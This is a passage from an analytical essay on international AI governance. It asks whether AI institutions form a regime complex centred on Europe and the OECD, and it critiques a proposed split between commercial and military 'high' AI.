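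Calling a group of institutions a complex still makes a claim that could be false, namely that events in one institution change what people do in another. If each institution would carry on in the same way without the others, the group is only a collection. Shared members and subjects can't settle the question, because two committees may discuss the same topic for years without reading each other's papers. Evidence of a complex would be one institution changing a rule and another amending its own, negotiating an exception or losing participants as a result.

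There are a few such adjustments in AI. European lawmakers adopted the OECD's revised definition of an AI system, EU members kept national security out of the Council of Europe's convention to match the AI Act, and the European code of practice included the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. All three cases involve Europe. Institutions elsewhere are less closely connected, and no other institution adopted the thresholds that the summits dropped.

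Open conflict between institutions would be further evidence of a regime complex. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that overlap can help or harm cooperation, depending on why actors turn it into a conflict over which norm should prevail. Governments rarely fight over a rule that they think makes no difference. So far they have argued much more about who should take part in AI governance than about which institution's rule applies.

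WAICO could show more clearly whether the institutions are connected. Suppose it approves a safety test for AI models, Indonesia accepts the results, and European regulators refuse to recognise them. The institutions are connected if the two sides then negotiate over recognition, or if companies press them to do so. If neither happens, WAICO has only added to the number of institutions. On the evidence so far, there is a small complex centred on Europe and the OECD, with a larger collection of bodies around it.

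### Commercial AI and strategic rivalry

A different objection, made by Max (2025) in *High vs. Low AGI*, is that the complex covers the wrong part of the problem. Max divides AI into two areas. "Low" AI consists of commercial systems that companies sell and regulators can inspect, while "high" AI consists of systems that states develop for defence, intelligence and national survival. A regime complex presupposes that several institutions govern one shared problem. According to Max, this describes low AI reasonably well, but in high AI there are only opposing sides, such as NATO and the Chinese military, which share neither norms nor any way to check on each other.

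The institutions' own limits give some support to this view. The UN bodies' mandate excludes military uses, the Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence, and governments wrote a similar exclusion into the AI Act. Jervis's conditions for a security regime also support it. A map of a hundred institutions can therefore make AI look more governed than it is, because most of them leave out the uses that rival powers fear most.

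Max also thinks that the two areas can remain separate for a long time, with cooperation on commercial standards continuing alongside an arms race. He draws on a 2020 study of EU-Russia relations, in which trade and energy links survived years of political hostility. He presents that situation as a stable equilibrium, but it ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the EU banned most Russian oil and coal and sharply cut its purchases of Russian gas. The example now suggests that commercial cooperation can survive a moderate rivalry but collapse in a severe one.

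The two kinds of AI are also hard to separate in practice. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which sell models to the public. American chip controls apply to commercial data centres because an army could use the same chips. Max accepts that governments move the boundary by declaring commercial technology a security matter. If they can do that to the most capable commercial models, his two areas overlap in the cases with the highest stakes.

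Dividing the field by problem would be more accurate than dividing it by type of system. Governments can share methods for testing a model even if they would never agree on how fast to develop the next one. A division by system would be awkward for the planned US–China incident channel, because neither government would know in the first few hours of a serious incident which of Max's two areas it was dealing with.
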